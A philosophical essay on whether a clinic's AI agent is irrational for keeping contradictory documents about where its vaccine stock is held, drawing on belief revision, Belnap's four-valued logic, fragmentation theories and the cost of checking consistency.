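D1 lists all the vaccine stock at Dock Street, and D3 lists it all at Hill Road. If nothing revises the clinic's document store, both can stay in it for years. Whether this makes the agent irrational depends on what rationality forbids and on whether keeping a document amounts to believing it.

### The norm of consistency

The simplest norm is that nobody should believe both $p$ and not-$p$. Lai's *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (2025) discusses a broader version, the Consistency Principle, which requires all of a person's beliefs to be consistent as a group. It is broader because beliefs can conflict as a group even when no two of them do. Almeida and Casals give an example with five statements: John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, they are compatriots, Massaguassú is not a country, and it is in Brazil.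 Anyone who accepted all five would have to give up at least one, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

D1 and D3 also conflict only given further facts. Let $p$ be "all the vaccine stock is at Dock Street" and $q$ be "all the vaccine stock is at Hill Road". Because the clinic has some stock and the two sites are different places, $q$ implies not-$p$. Someone who believes D1, D3 and these facts is therefore committed to both $p$ and not-$p$, even if they have never thought "the stock is not at Dock Street".

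Having two beliefs that conflict is different from believing a contradiction. If someone believes that $p$ and separately believes that not-$p$, either belief could be true, whereas a single belief that "$p$ and not-$p$" could not be. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, asks how anyone would act to satisfy their desires if $p$ and not-$p$ were both true. The question has no obvious answer. A nurse who thinks the vaccines are at Dock Street goes there, but no journey would suit a nurse who thought that all the vaccines were there and none were.

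Hardly anyone defends believing an outright contradiction. Whether beliefs must always be consistent with one another is more controversial.

### The preface paradox

David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. In Lai's version, Anna has written a history book after years of study and believes every claim in it. She also knows that she makes mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one claim in the book is false. Each of her beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

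The clinic could be in the same position. Suppose its store holds 300 documents, each with a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Someone at the clinic could reasonably rely on each document and still be confident that the store contains a mistake.

Lai reports that Peter Klein thinks believing each claim in a large inconsistent set of claims can be rational, and even admirable, since it shows a readiness to reconsider. Others, including Dana Nelkin and Sharon Ryan, deny that Anna is fully justified in believing each claim in her book.

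Lai argues that Anna is not inconsistent. If her beliefs formed a single system in which all of them were always available, she would have no more reason to expect an error than the author of a two-sentence book who had all the evidence in mind. If her beliefs are divided up, the Consistency Principle doesn't apply to her, because it covers only beliefs in a single system. Neither half of this argument is convincing. Perfect recall of the evidence would not make the evidence reliable, and Anna may know that careful history books usually contain errors. Lai replies that such doubts lead to scepticism about everything, but a known error rate is ordinary evidence. And if a norm doesn't apply to someone's beliefs, it follows at most that the person is blameless, and the beliefs could still be inconsistent.

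The paradox is a good reason to tolerate some inconsistency in a large collection, but it does little to excuse believing both D1 and D3. If $n$ statements cannot all be true, then at least one is false whatever happens, so their chances of being false add up to at least 1. Their average chance of being true is therefore at most

$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The 300 documents and the claim that one of them is wrong can all be very likely at once, with each statement's probability as high as 300/301, or about 99.7%. D1 and D3 can't both be more than 50% likely. If one is 90% likely to be true, the other is at most 10% likely, so nobody who took the conflict into account could have good evidence for both.

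### How one contradiction can spread

In classical logic, any conclusion at all follows from a contradiction. Let $x$ be an unrelated sentence, such as "the clinic is closed on Mondays":

1. $p$. (D1)
2. $q$. (D3)
3. If $q$, then not-$p$. (The clinic has stock, and the sites differ.)
4. Not-$p$. (From 2 and 3)
5. $p$ or $x$. (From 1, since "or" requires only one part to be true)
6. $x$. (From 4 and 5)

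The same steps would prove that the clinic is open on Mondays. People don't reason this way, and there is no sign that language models do either. But the derivation is a problem for theories on which people believe whatever follows from their beliefs, because those theories imply that anyone with contradictory beliefs, even from a single clerical error, believes every claim.

The formal theory of belief revision that Makinson later helped to develop represents a person's beliefs in this way, as a belief set. A belief set is closed under logical consequence, so it contains everything that follows from its members. It probably best describes what someone is committed to, since nobody could think of all its members. There is only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence in the language, so the theory does not distinguish a clinic with one wrong address from a clinic whose records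 are complete nonsense.

A belief base is instead a finite list of the beliefs someone explicitly holds. It can contain D1 and D3 without containing $x$, and two inconsistent bases can have different contents. A document store is much more like a belief base than a closed set. Almeida and Casals describe three basic ways of changing beliefs, and document stores have a counterpart of each. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing, which is how an append-only store handles D3. Contraction removes a belief. Revision adds a belief and removes enough of the old ones to restore consistency, which is what write-time revision is meant to do.

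Treating the store as a base keeps the contradiction from spreading through the list, but the agent still needs a way to draw conclusions from a list that contains both D1 and D3.

### Belnap's four values

Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for this problem in "How a Computer Should Think" (1977). He imagined a computer that answers questions by reasoning from what people have told it. These people are generally reliable but make mistakes, and they may contradict one another without knowing it. Belnap wanted to keep a small inconsistency from leading the computer to irrelevant conclusions.

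For each sentence, the computer keeps track of whether anyone has told it that the sentence is true and, separately, whether anyone has told it that the sentence is false. That gives four possible values:

- T: told true only
- F: told false only
- B: told both
- N: told neither

These values describe the computer's information. Marking a sentence B does not mean that the sentence really is both true and false.

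Suppose the clinic's software knows that the sites differ and applies this fact whenever it records an address. It would then mark its sentences like this:

| Sentence | Source for "true" | Source for "false" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the vaccine stock is at Dock Street ($p$) | D1 | D3 | B |
| All the vaccine stock is at Hill Road ($q$) | D3 | D1 | B |
| Dock Street has working refrigeration | None | D2 | F |
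| Vaccines must stay refrigerated | The agent's instructions | None | T |
| The clinic is closed on Mondays ($x$) | None | None | N |

The computer works out the value of a longer sentence from tables such as those in TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*. "Not" swaps T and F and leaves B and N unchanged. An "and" sentence counts as told true if both parts do, and as told false if either part does. An "or" sentence counts as told true if either part does, and as told false if both parts do. If the premises of a valid argument all have the value T or B, the conclusion also has the value T or B.

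This blocks the derivation at its last step. Not-$p$ has the value B. "$p$ or $x$" has the value T, because $p$ is told true and $x$ is not told false. But $x$ has the value N, so the step from these two premises to $x$ is invalid. The computer can keep using its information about refrigeration without drawing any conclusion about Mondays.

The drawback is that Belnap's logic no longer guarantees an ordinary and useful form of inference. For example, if a parcel is at the front desk or in the storeroom, and it is not at the front desk, people conclude that it is in the storeroom. The logic also does not detect conflicts. If the software had not applied the fact that the sites differ, it would have marked both $p$ and $q$ as T.

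Belnap's approach is attractive in practice because restoring consistency takes time. The logician Arnon Avron, whom Slater (2007) quotes in *paraconsistent logic and computer science*, points out that a knowledge base has to keep working in the meantime. The clinic, for example, still has to order bandages while it finds out where the vaccines are.

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) combine this idea with language models in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They ask a model whether it can verify a statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. A program then reasons from both answers using a related logic. They applied this method to 228 statements about the safety of medicines and 712 more that the program had inferred, and found 92 statements that came out both true and false. Many of these were medically serious errors, such as an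 inference that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma. The contradictions stayed local and did not make everything provable.

Four values may be too few for a more complicated system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes several computers that report to a server. If one reports that a sentence is told true only, and another reports that it is told both true and false, the server needs a further value to record both reports. *How a computer might think* (Basu 2026) reads N as "not known yet" and adds a value for what is unknowable.

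### Documents as reports

Belnap's reading of the values suggests a simple argument that the agent has no contradictory beliefs. Its documents may be reports. It can be true both that someone reported the stock was at Dock Street and that someone reported it was at Hill Road, just as a detective can keep two incompatible witness statements in one file. The agent would believe only that it had received the reports.

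But an agent that holds documents as reports has to use them as reports. The clinic's agent read D1 and sent the nurse to Dock Street, as it would if it believed $p$. If it had believed only that somebody had reported $p$, it would have had some reason to ask who reported it and whether anyone had reported otherwise. Calling the entries "reports" in the software's manual would not change how the agent used them.

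If every document counts as a report, an agent would have many beliefs about its records but hardly any about vaccines until it accepted what it had retrieved. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to credit agents with stored beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, for example, could no longer say that the sentences in a Smallville agent's record are its beliefs about the town.

### Lewis on Nassau Street

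The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), explained how someone can really have inconsistent beliefs without believing everything. His example was his own mistaken picture of Princeton. He used to believe three things, taking "roughly" to mean within 20 degrees:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east-west.
- The nearby railroad runs roughly north-south.
- The street and the railroad are roughly parallel.

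Lewis held that he believed each of these but did not believe all three together. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

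Lewis asked what is true "according to" any body of information, including data banks and encyclopedias as well as systems of belief. He answered that a sentence is true according to the whole body if it is true according to at least one fragment. Ordinary logic can apply without restriction within a fragment, but reasoning that combines premises from conflicting fragments fails.

Lewis also mentions a more cautious rule, on which a sentence must be true according to every fragment. Suppose that D1 is in one fragment, D3 is in another, and both fragments contain the facts about stock and sites. The approaches then give different results:

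| Rule | $p$ | $q$ | $p$ and $q$ | $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that follows in classical logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belnap: at least told true | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lewis: true in some fragment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| True in every fragment | No | No | No | No |

If Belnap's computer has been told "$p$" and has been told "$q$", it has to accept that it has been told "$p$ and $q$". Lewis's rule doesn't require this, which seems closer to how people with inconsistent beliefs behave. Even the last rule supports "the stock is at Dock Street or Hill Road", and a nurse who heard that would know to check before setting out.

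Egan spells out the behaviour that would make Lewis's description appropriate. When Lewis is on Nassau Street and someone asks him which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. Wherever he is, he treats the street and the tracks as parallel. He acts on one consistent picture at some times and a different one at others, but never behaves like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible layout.

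Egan therefore thinks it isn't enough to let a single list of beliefs be inconsistent. Such a list would include all three of Lewis's beliefs but wouldn't show which way he would point. Frank Ramsey had called belief a map by which we steer. Egan, following Seth Yalcin, prefers to think of an atlas from which people select a map. A full description of someone's beliefs would include what is on each page, when the person turns to it, and what evidence would change it, because new evidence often changes some pages and not others.

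### Access tables for a document store

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, develop this idea with an example very close to a document store. An ordinary phone book lists people by name, and a reverse phone book lists the same entries by number. Computer hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books because they made it easy to find out whose number was whose. The two books contain the same information but make it available for different purposes. Elga and Rayo note that database designers face this trade-off all the time.

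People's memories are similar. Elga and Rayo's character Jack can't name the person who lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H. To describe such a person, they use an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with the information available in it. Here is one for the clinic's agent, on the assumption that its search returns a single document and that a change of wording is enough to swap D1 and D3:

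| Question | Document retrieved | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| "Where do I collect Monday's vaccines?" | D1 | The stock is at Dock Street |
| "Which site has all our vaccine stock?" | D3 | The stock is at Hill Road |
| "Are the fridges at Dock Street working?" | D2 | Dock Street has had no refrigeration since March |

The table describes the agent better than the statement that it believes both D1 and D3. Elga and Rayo show why with two witnesses to a crime. One picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a beardless face. The other does the reverse. Both could be described as believing that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't, though they would do opposite things. Similarly, a second clinic could have the same documents but a different embedding model, so that its search returned D3 for the first question and D1 for the second, and its nurse went to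 Hill Road.

Elga and Rayo (2021) later turned such tables into a theory of rational choice in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Each situation has its own probabilities, and a person should choose the action with the best expected results according to the probabilities for their situation. By that standard, sending the nurse to Dock Street could be rational given D1, whatever else was in the store.

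### Norby's objection

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that fragmentation merely redescribes what it is supposed to explain. His example is a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street conflict much as Lewis's did. A defender of fragmentation would say that Magellan acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But if a fragment's being active means only that the person is disposed to act on the beliefs in it, the explanation is just that Magellan acts on a belief when he is disposed to act on it.

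One could avoid this by finding out what brings a belief to mind, such as a recent reminder or a helpful cue. But Norby says the cues would then be the explanation, and the fragments would be unnecessary. He also doubts that fragments match any real divisions in memory. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, even if both sets of facts are in the same memory system.

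The circularity part of the objection has less force against a document store. An engineer can calculate which document a search will return without knowing what the agent will do with it. "The agent will act on D1 if its search returns D1" is therefore a real prediction, and it is sometimes false, because models can fail to use what they retrieve. But Norby's other point becomes stronger, because once the engineer knows the similarity scores, the word "fragment" doesn't explain anything more.

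Defenders of fragmentation have replied in different ways. Bendaña and Mandelbaum tie fragments to how the mind actually stores information. Elga and Rayo say that access tables explain behaviour by revealing patterns in it and need not correspond to any particular mechanism. They admit that a table with too many rows would merely list dispositions, and say the rows should be fine enough to account for what the person does but broad enough to describe it systematically. Egan agrees that some such limit is necessary and calls the question of which limit to choose open and urgent.

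By that limit, the clinic's agent is a poor example of fragmentation. D1 and D3 scored almost the same for the nurse's question, so an accurate table would need a row for nearly every wording of it. The agent would be a better example if questions about collections always returned D1 and questions about deliveries always returned D3. It would then have one picture of the clinic for collections and another for deliveries, much as Lewis had one for walking and one for the train.

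Norby also objects that if believing something requires only acting on it in some circumstances, too many states will count as beliefs. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you let it pass and act as if it were during that conversation. You still don't believe that it's gold. An agent that used D3 to answer one oddly worded question might likewise be going along with what it says without believing it.

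Elga and Rayo can answer this because they reject the view that access in a single situation is enough for belief. They would say that someone believes $p$ if their access table predicts enough of the behaviour people expect from a believer. This makes it hard for the clinic's agent to have contradictory beliefs about the stock. If nearly every question about vaccines returns D1, the agent may believe D1, but it uses D3 too little to believe it as well. If the questions return D1 and D3 equally often and unpredictably, it is doubtful that the agent believes either.

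Fragmentation may not explain every failure to combine information. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate, and thinks fragmentation is a promising account of such cases but "a crude simplification". *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival approach to limited access, which concerns how representations are processed. If a model relies on an outdated statement when the correction is in the same short input, processing looks like the better explanation, because no search has separated the two statements.

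### Believing both and being irrational

A much simpler view is that the subject believes both $p$ and not-$p$, and is irrational to that extent. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not: On Multiplying Classes of Belief-like States*, calls this the rationality gambit and contrasts it with the disunity gambit, which divides the mind into fragments. Thompson says that on the disunity gambit, one can assess each fragment but may have nothing useful to say about the rationality of the whole, and that a conflict between fragments does not by itself make the person irrational.

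The simpler view has the advantage of counting Lewis's error as a real mistake. He was wrong about Princeton and could have discovered it from what he already believed. Elga and Rayo's example of the two witnesses shows that "believes both" is incomplete, but it doesn't show that it is false. One can say that a witness believes both things, use an access table to predict when each belief will guide her, and still criticise her for the conflict.

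Egan's own account leaves room for such criticism, because describing a mind as fragmented doesn't settle whether the agent is rational. He thinks fragmentation can be rational, for instance as a way to keep unreliable beliefs from affecting everything else. It can also be better to have a well-supported belief in one fragment than not to have it at all. But he thinks some divisions are much worse than others. Someone driving in Baltimore can sensibly leave their beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick unused, but using those instead of their beliefs about Baltimore would be a disaster.

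Weiskopf gave Otto's defenders two options, that his notebook entries are not beliefs or that they are the beliefs of a particularly irrational person. Fragmentation offers a third. The entries could be beliefs that guide Otto in different situations, and he might be no more irrational than Lewis was. But this defence needs something to keep the conflicting beliefs apart. If one search returns both D1 and D3, they are in the context window together, and we can no longer defend the agent by appealing to separate fragments if it acts on one and ignores the other.

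## When a contradiction in the store is a failure of rationality

People seldom blame someone for missing a contradiction that was very hard to find. Likewise, whether the clinic's agent is irrational for keeping both D1 and D3 should depend on what it could have done to find the conflict and how much work that would have taken.

### The cost of checking consistency

Suppose the clinic's store has grown to 10,000 documents, which form 49,995,000 pairs. A program that compared 1,000 pairs a second would take just under 14 hours to check them all. That is far too slow when a nurse is waiting for an answer, but the clinic could run the program over a weekend. After that, comparing each new document with the 10,000 already there would take ten seconds. The program would find the conflict between D1 and D3 if it were given the facts about the clinic that make them incompatible.

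People could not do the same with their memories. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, roughly estimated that a person's mind holds 2.3 million words, concepts, facts, goals and memories of events. These form about 2.6 trillion pairs, and comparing every pair would take more than 80 years even at the program's speed.

Comparing pairs also misses some conflicts. Suppose the store contains D1 and two other documents:

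- All vaccine stock is kept at Dock Street.
- Our stock of flu vaccine is in the same building as the pharmacist's office.
- The pharmacist's office is at Hill Road.

Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. The store has about 167 billion sets of three documents, which would take the program more than five years to compare. Sets of four would take it over 13,000 years.

A truth table tests any number of statements at once. It has one line for each way in which the basic statements could be true or false, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes all of them true. Here is the table for D1, D3 and the fact that they can't both be right:

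| D1: the stock is at Dock Street | D3: the stock is at Hill Road | The stock is not at both sites |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | False |
| True | False | True |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

No line of the truth table has "true" in every column, so the three beliefs are inconsistent. Two basic statements need only four lines, but each additional basic statement doubles the number of lines.

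Cherniak worked out how far an ideal computer could get with this method. It checks one line in the time that light takes to cross a proton, which comes to roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ lines a second. In 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, it would check fewer than $2 \times 10^{41}$ lines. A table for 138 independent statements has

$$2^{138} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{41}$$

lines, so the computer could not finish it. A computer a million times faster would manage only about 20 more statements.

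The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* traces this calculation to Cherniak's 1986 book *Minimal Rationality* and gives a version with 140 beliefs, but mistakenly describes the lines of the table as pairs of beliefs. A set of 140 beliefs has only 9,730 pairs, which the clinic's program could compare in under ten seconds.

Cherniak was arguing against a principle associated with W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that we must interpret people as perfectly consistent apart from confusions they can correct. The calculation is a strong argument against it, because nobody could maintain perfect consistency by this method, even with a few hundred beliefs. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, an article with the same title as the later book, had already argued that a creature can have beliefs and desires with only minimal rationality and imperfect powers of deduction.

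But a truth table is an especially slow test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, efficient tests exist for a restricted class of statements called Horn clauses. These include plain facts, rules with a single conclusion ("if the fridges are off, the vaccines will spoil") and statements that certain things can't all be true. The three statements in the table above are all Horn clauses. "The stock is at Dock Street or Hill Road" is not, because it leaves two possibilities open.

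Nobody has published a method that efficiently checks every set of statements built with "and", "or" and "not" for consistency. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that the problem was still publicly unsolved in late November 2026 and that most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

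Cherniak's number also doesn't measure how hard any particular contradiction is to find. Once something brings D1 and D3 together, finding the contradiction between them takes a single comparison.

### Harman on logic and reasoning

Even with a perfect test of consistency, the agent would still have to decide what to do with the result. Harman (1984) argues in *Logic and Reasoning* that philosophers often confuse logic, which concerns what follows from what, with reasoning, which is the process of changing one's view. Reasoning involves giving up old beliefs as well as adding new ones.

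Suppose the agent believes D1, and believes that if D1 is right, Monday's delivery went to Dock Street. It follows logically that the delivery went to Dock Street. But if the driver has a signed receipt from Hill Road, the agent should start to doubt D1 instead of drawing that conclusion. Logic also doesn't settle whether to give up D1 or D3, or how long to look for such conflicts.

In *Change in View* (1986), Harman advises that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". *In Defense of Clutter*, by Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, explains that he used this principle to argue against the view that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Memory is finite, and filling it with these consequences would leave no room for anything else. The principle covers only explicit beliefs, because implicit ones, such as the belief that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, take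 up no space.

This excuses the agent for not storing every consequence of D3, such as that the vaccines aren't at Dock Street or in the car park. It is a poor excuse for also keeping D1, because the location of the vaccines is not trivial, and an agent that noticed the conflict would often end up with one fewer document to store.

Harman's remarks about consistency are more relevant. He thinks that even the rule "Avoid inconsistency!" has exceptions. When people discover that their beliefs conflict, but see no easy fix and have no time to work out the best response, he says they should sometimes "acquiesce in the contradiction while trying to keep it fairly isolated". Harman (2011), in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*, adds that people with limited resources should not normally use much of them to check their beliefs for consistency.

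On this view, an unnoticed conflict among 10,000 documents is no sign of irrationality. That doesn't mean the agent can skip every check, because Harman objects to using significant resources, and some checks take very little. Suppose a second search, for other documents about where the vaccines are, adds one second to each answer, and a wrong address delays a nurse by an hour. The search saves time overall if it prevents more than one wrong trip in 3,600 answers. If a wrong trip could also lead to a patient receiving a spoiled vaccine, the search is worthwhile even if it helps much less often. An agent also has to notice a contradiction before it can follow Harman's recommendation to keep it isolated.

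His advice about clutter even gives the agent a reason to check. Disk space is cheap, so an agent is limited mainly by how much text it can use well in its context window. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 tokens per question to 512, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 45% to 32%, although the retrieved text always included the newest statement. Most of the errors were on questions where the search had also returned an outdated statement. An outdated address is clutter in a practical sense, since it takes up room and can mislead the model.

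Philosophers disagree about whether a standard of rationality must be achievable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that judges people by how close their beliefs come to those of an ideal reasoner with unlimited memory and computing power. An ideal reasoner would have no inconsistent beliefs, so anyone who has them falls short. The opposing view appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody is required to do what they can't.

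These views conflict less than they seem to, because one can assess a set of beliefs without blaming whoever holds them. If D1 and D3 are beliefs, the agent would be better off without one of them, even if the conflict was hard to find. Whether the agent did anything wrong is a separate question, and it is the one that matters to a clinic deciding what to fix.

### Four cases with D1 and D3

Philosophers could describe the agent's documents as beliefs, as beliefs in separate fragments that guide it at different times, or as reports it has yet to accept. The table shows whether a contradiction between documents is a failure of rationality under each description. In every case except the last, the stock stays in one place.

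| Case | If documents are beliefs | If they are beliefs in separate fragments | If they are reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never retrieves either document | Contradictory beliefs, but excusable | No failure, since each fragment is consistent | No failure |
| It retrieves D1 on Monday and D3 on Thursday, and gives opposite answers | Contradictory beliefs that affect what it does | Each answer is reasonable, but the division is a bad one | It accepts a single report each day without looking for others |
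| Both are in its context window, and it ignores the conflict | Irrational | Irrational, since nothing separates them | Irrational, since it disregards conflicting evidence |
| D1 conflicts with its instructions | Contradictory beliefs, excusable until it retrieves D1 | Irrational if it follows D1, since the instructions are always present | No failure until it relies on D1 |

In the first case, the documents count as beliefs only on a generous definition. If a belief is something the agent would retrieve for most of the tasks it matters to, neither document qualifies unless those tasks never arise. Perhaps the clinic has stopped giving vaccinations and nobody asks about them. The conflict then does no harm, and looking for it would waste time. If nurses do ask where the vaccines are and the search returns neither document, something is badly wrong with the search. The contradiction isn't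 the problem, since the agent would be just as unhelpful if D1 and D3 agreed.

The second case does involve a mistake. The agent sent one nurse to Dock Street and another to Hill Road, so at least one of them went to the wrong place. Someone who thinks the documents are reports can't treat this as only a conflict between documents, because the agent accepted each report when it acted on it. It changed its mind between Monday and Thursday without any new reason to. Both nurses wanted to know the same thing, so the agent had no good reason to view the clinic differently on the two days, even if each answer made sense given what was available at the time, as a defender of fragmentation can say.

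The agent's mistake is more serious if the agent could have discovered it. If it records its answers and can search them, it could have found Monday's answer before replying on Thursday. If it keeps no record and its software permits only one search per question, it had no way to discover on Thursday that anything was wrong. Opposite answers can also both be right, as they would have been if the clinic had moved its stock on Wednesday and stored D3 that afternoon.

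The third case is the clearest failure of rationality because none of the usual excuses apply. The agent doesn't have to search 49,995,000 pairs, and its two documents aren't in fragments that guide it at different times. Calling the documents reports doesn't excuse the agent either, since a detective who reads two incompatible statements and acts on one without noticing the conflict is doing the job badly. The agent doesn't have to resolve the conflict. It could tell the nurse that the records give two addresses and that she should phone before setting out. It could also take the conflict into account and follow D3 because D3 is newer.

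A context window can be as long as a novel, however, so two contradictory sentences in it may be 300 pages apart. Missing that contradiction is more forgivable than missing one in a list of four statements, as the Qwen models sometimes did.

Some models may also be unable to notice such contradictions reliably, however short the text. A model that can't see that two addresses conflict is not to blame for that, but it is still a poor reasoner about addresses, even if "ought" implies "can". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can describe a limitation with or without evaluating it. Nobody blames young children for being unable to run a mile in under four minutes, but they still aren't excellent runners.

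Finally, suppose the clinic has moved its vaccines and the manager adds to the agent's instructions that all vaccine stock is now at Hill Road. D1 is still in the store, so a document now conflicts with one of the agent's commitments. Before the agent retrieves D1, it is in the same position as Waldo with his old note about the museum, and whether it contradicts itself depends on whether D1 is one of its beliefs.

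Fragmentation helps less here than with D1 and D3. The agent's instructions are in its context window every time it answers, so they are present whenever D1 guides an answer. If the agent retrieves D1 and sends the nurse to Dock Street anyway, it has ignored a conflict within its context window, as in the third case.

However, the agent shouldn't automatically side with its instructions. If the retrieved document were a notice from this morning that the vaccines had gone back to Dock Street, the instructions might be out of date. An agent that rejected every document that conflicted with what it already accepted would be consistent, but its commitments would fail the requirement that other information be able to change a belief.

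The descriptions therefore differ mainly over documents the agent isn't using. Calling these documents beliefs means that the agent's beliefs contradict each other, rather than only its files, as they would if the documents were reports. Once the agent acts on a document, both descriptions lead to similar verdicts, and the verdicts are the same when both sides of the conflict are in its context window. One can criticise the agent for ignoring D3, or for never looking for it, without first deciding whether D3 was a belief.

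### Faults in the agent and faults in the store

An agent that sends a nurse to the wrong address may have gone wrong in its reasoning or in how it searches and updates its store. To find out which, the clinic could put D1 and D3 into the context window together and ask the nurse's question again. If the agent still sends her to Dock Street without comment, the fault is in its attitudes, meaning what it accepts and how it reasons from that. Better search alone would not fix this. If the agent notices the conflict, its reasoning is probably sound, and the problem is that it rarely retrieves the two documents together.

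A contradiction in the store can reflect a fault in the agent's habits. Suppose the model decides when to search and is allowed to edit the store. It could have looked for a second source before sending anyone across town. When the manager told it about the move, it could have found D1 and marked it as out of date. An agent that regularly fails to do these things is like someone who never rereads their own notes. Each of its answers may be reasonable given what it has retrieved, but it keeps making mistakes it could easily prevent.

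Harman's account of reasoning suggests that such habits can be irrational as well as careless. If reasoning is the process of changing one's view, then how someone goes about it is open to rational criticism, including whether they ever look for reasons to change. One might instead say that the habits are only careless, because rationality concerns only how well someone's beliefs fit the evidence they have. The broader view seems better for agents that manage their own stores, since so much of what they get right or wrong depends on when they search and what they save.

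The criticism applies only to choices the agent can make. If fixed rules limit the model to one search with one result, and it receives D1, it does nothing wrong by relying on D1, provided it had no sign of a problem. Whoever wrote the rules is at fault. One could still count the search software as part of the agent and call the whole system irrational, but the clinic would have to change the software either way.

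Sometimes the agent can't edit the store, for example because the clinic gives it read-only access to records that the building manager maintains. A contradiction there is a defect in the records, as it would be in a filing cabinet, and the manager should correct it. But once the agent has seen both addresses, it can tell the manager that they conflict and warn the nurse. If it can save its own notes, it can also record which address turned out to be right. If it does none of this and relies on D1 again the next day, the manager is responsible for the bad record, but the agent is at fault for relying on it.
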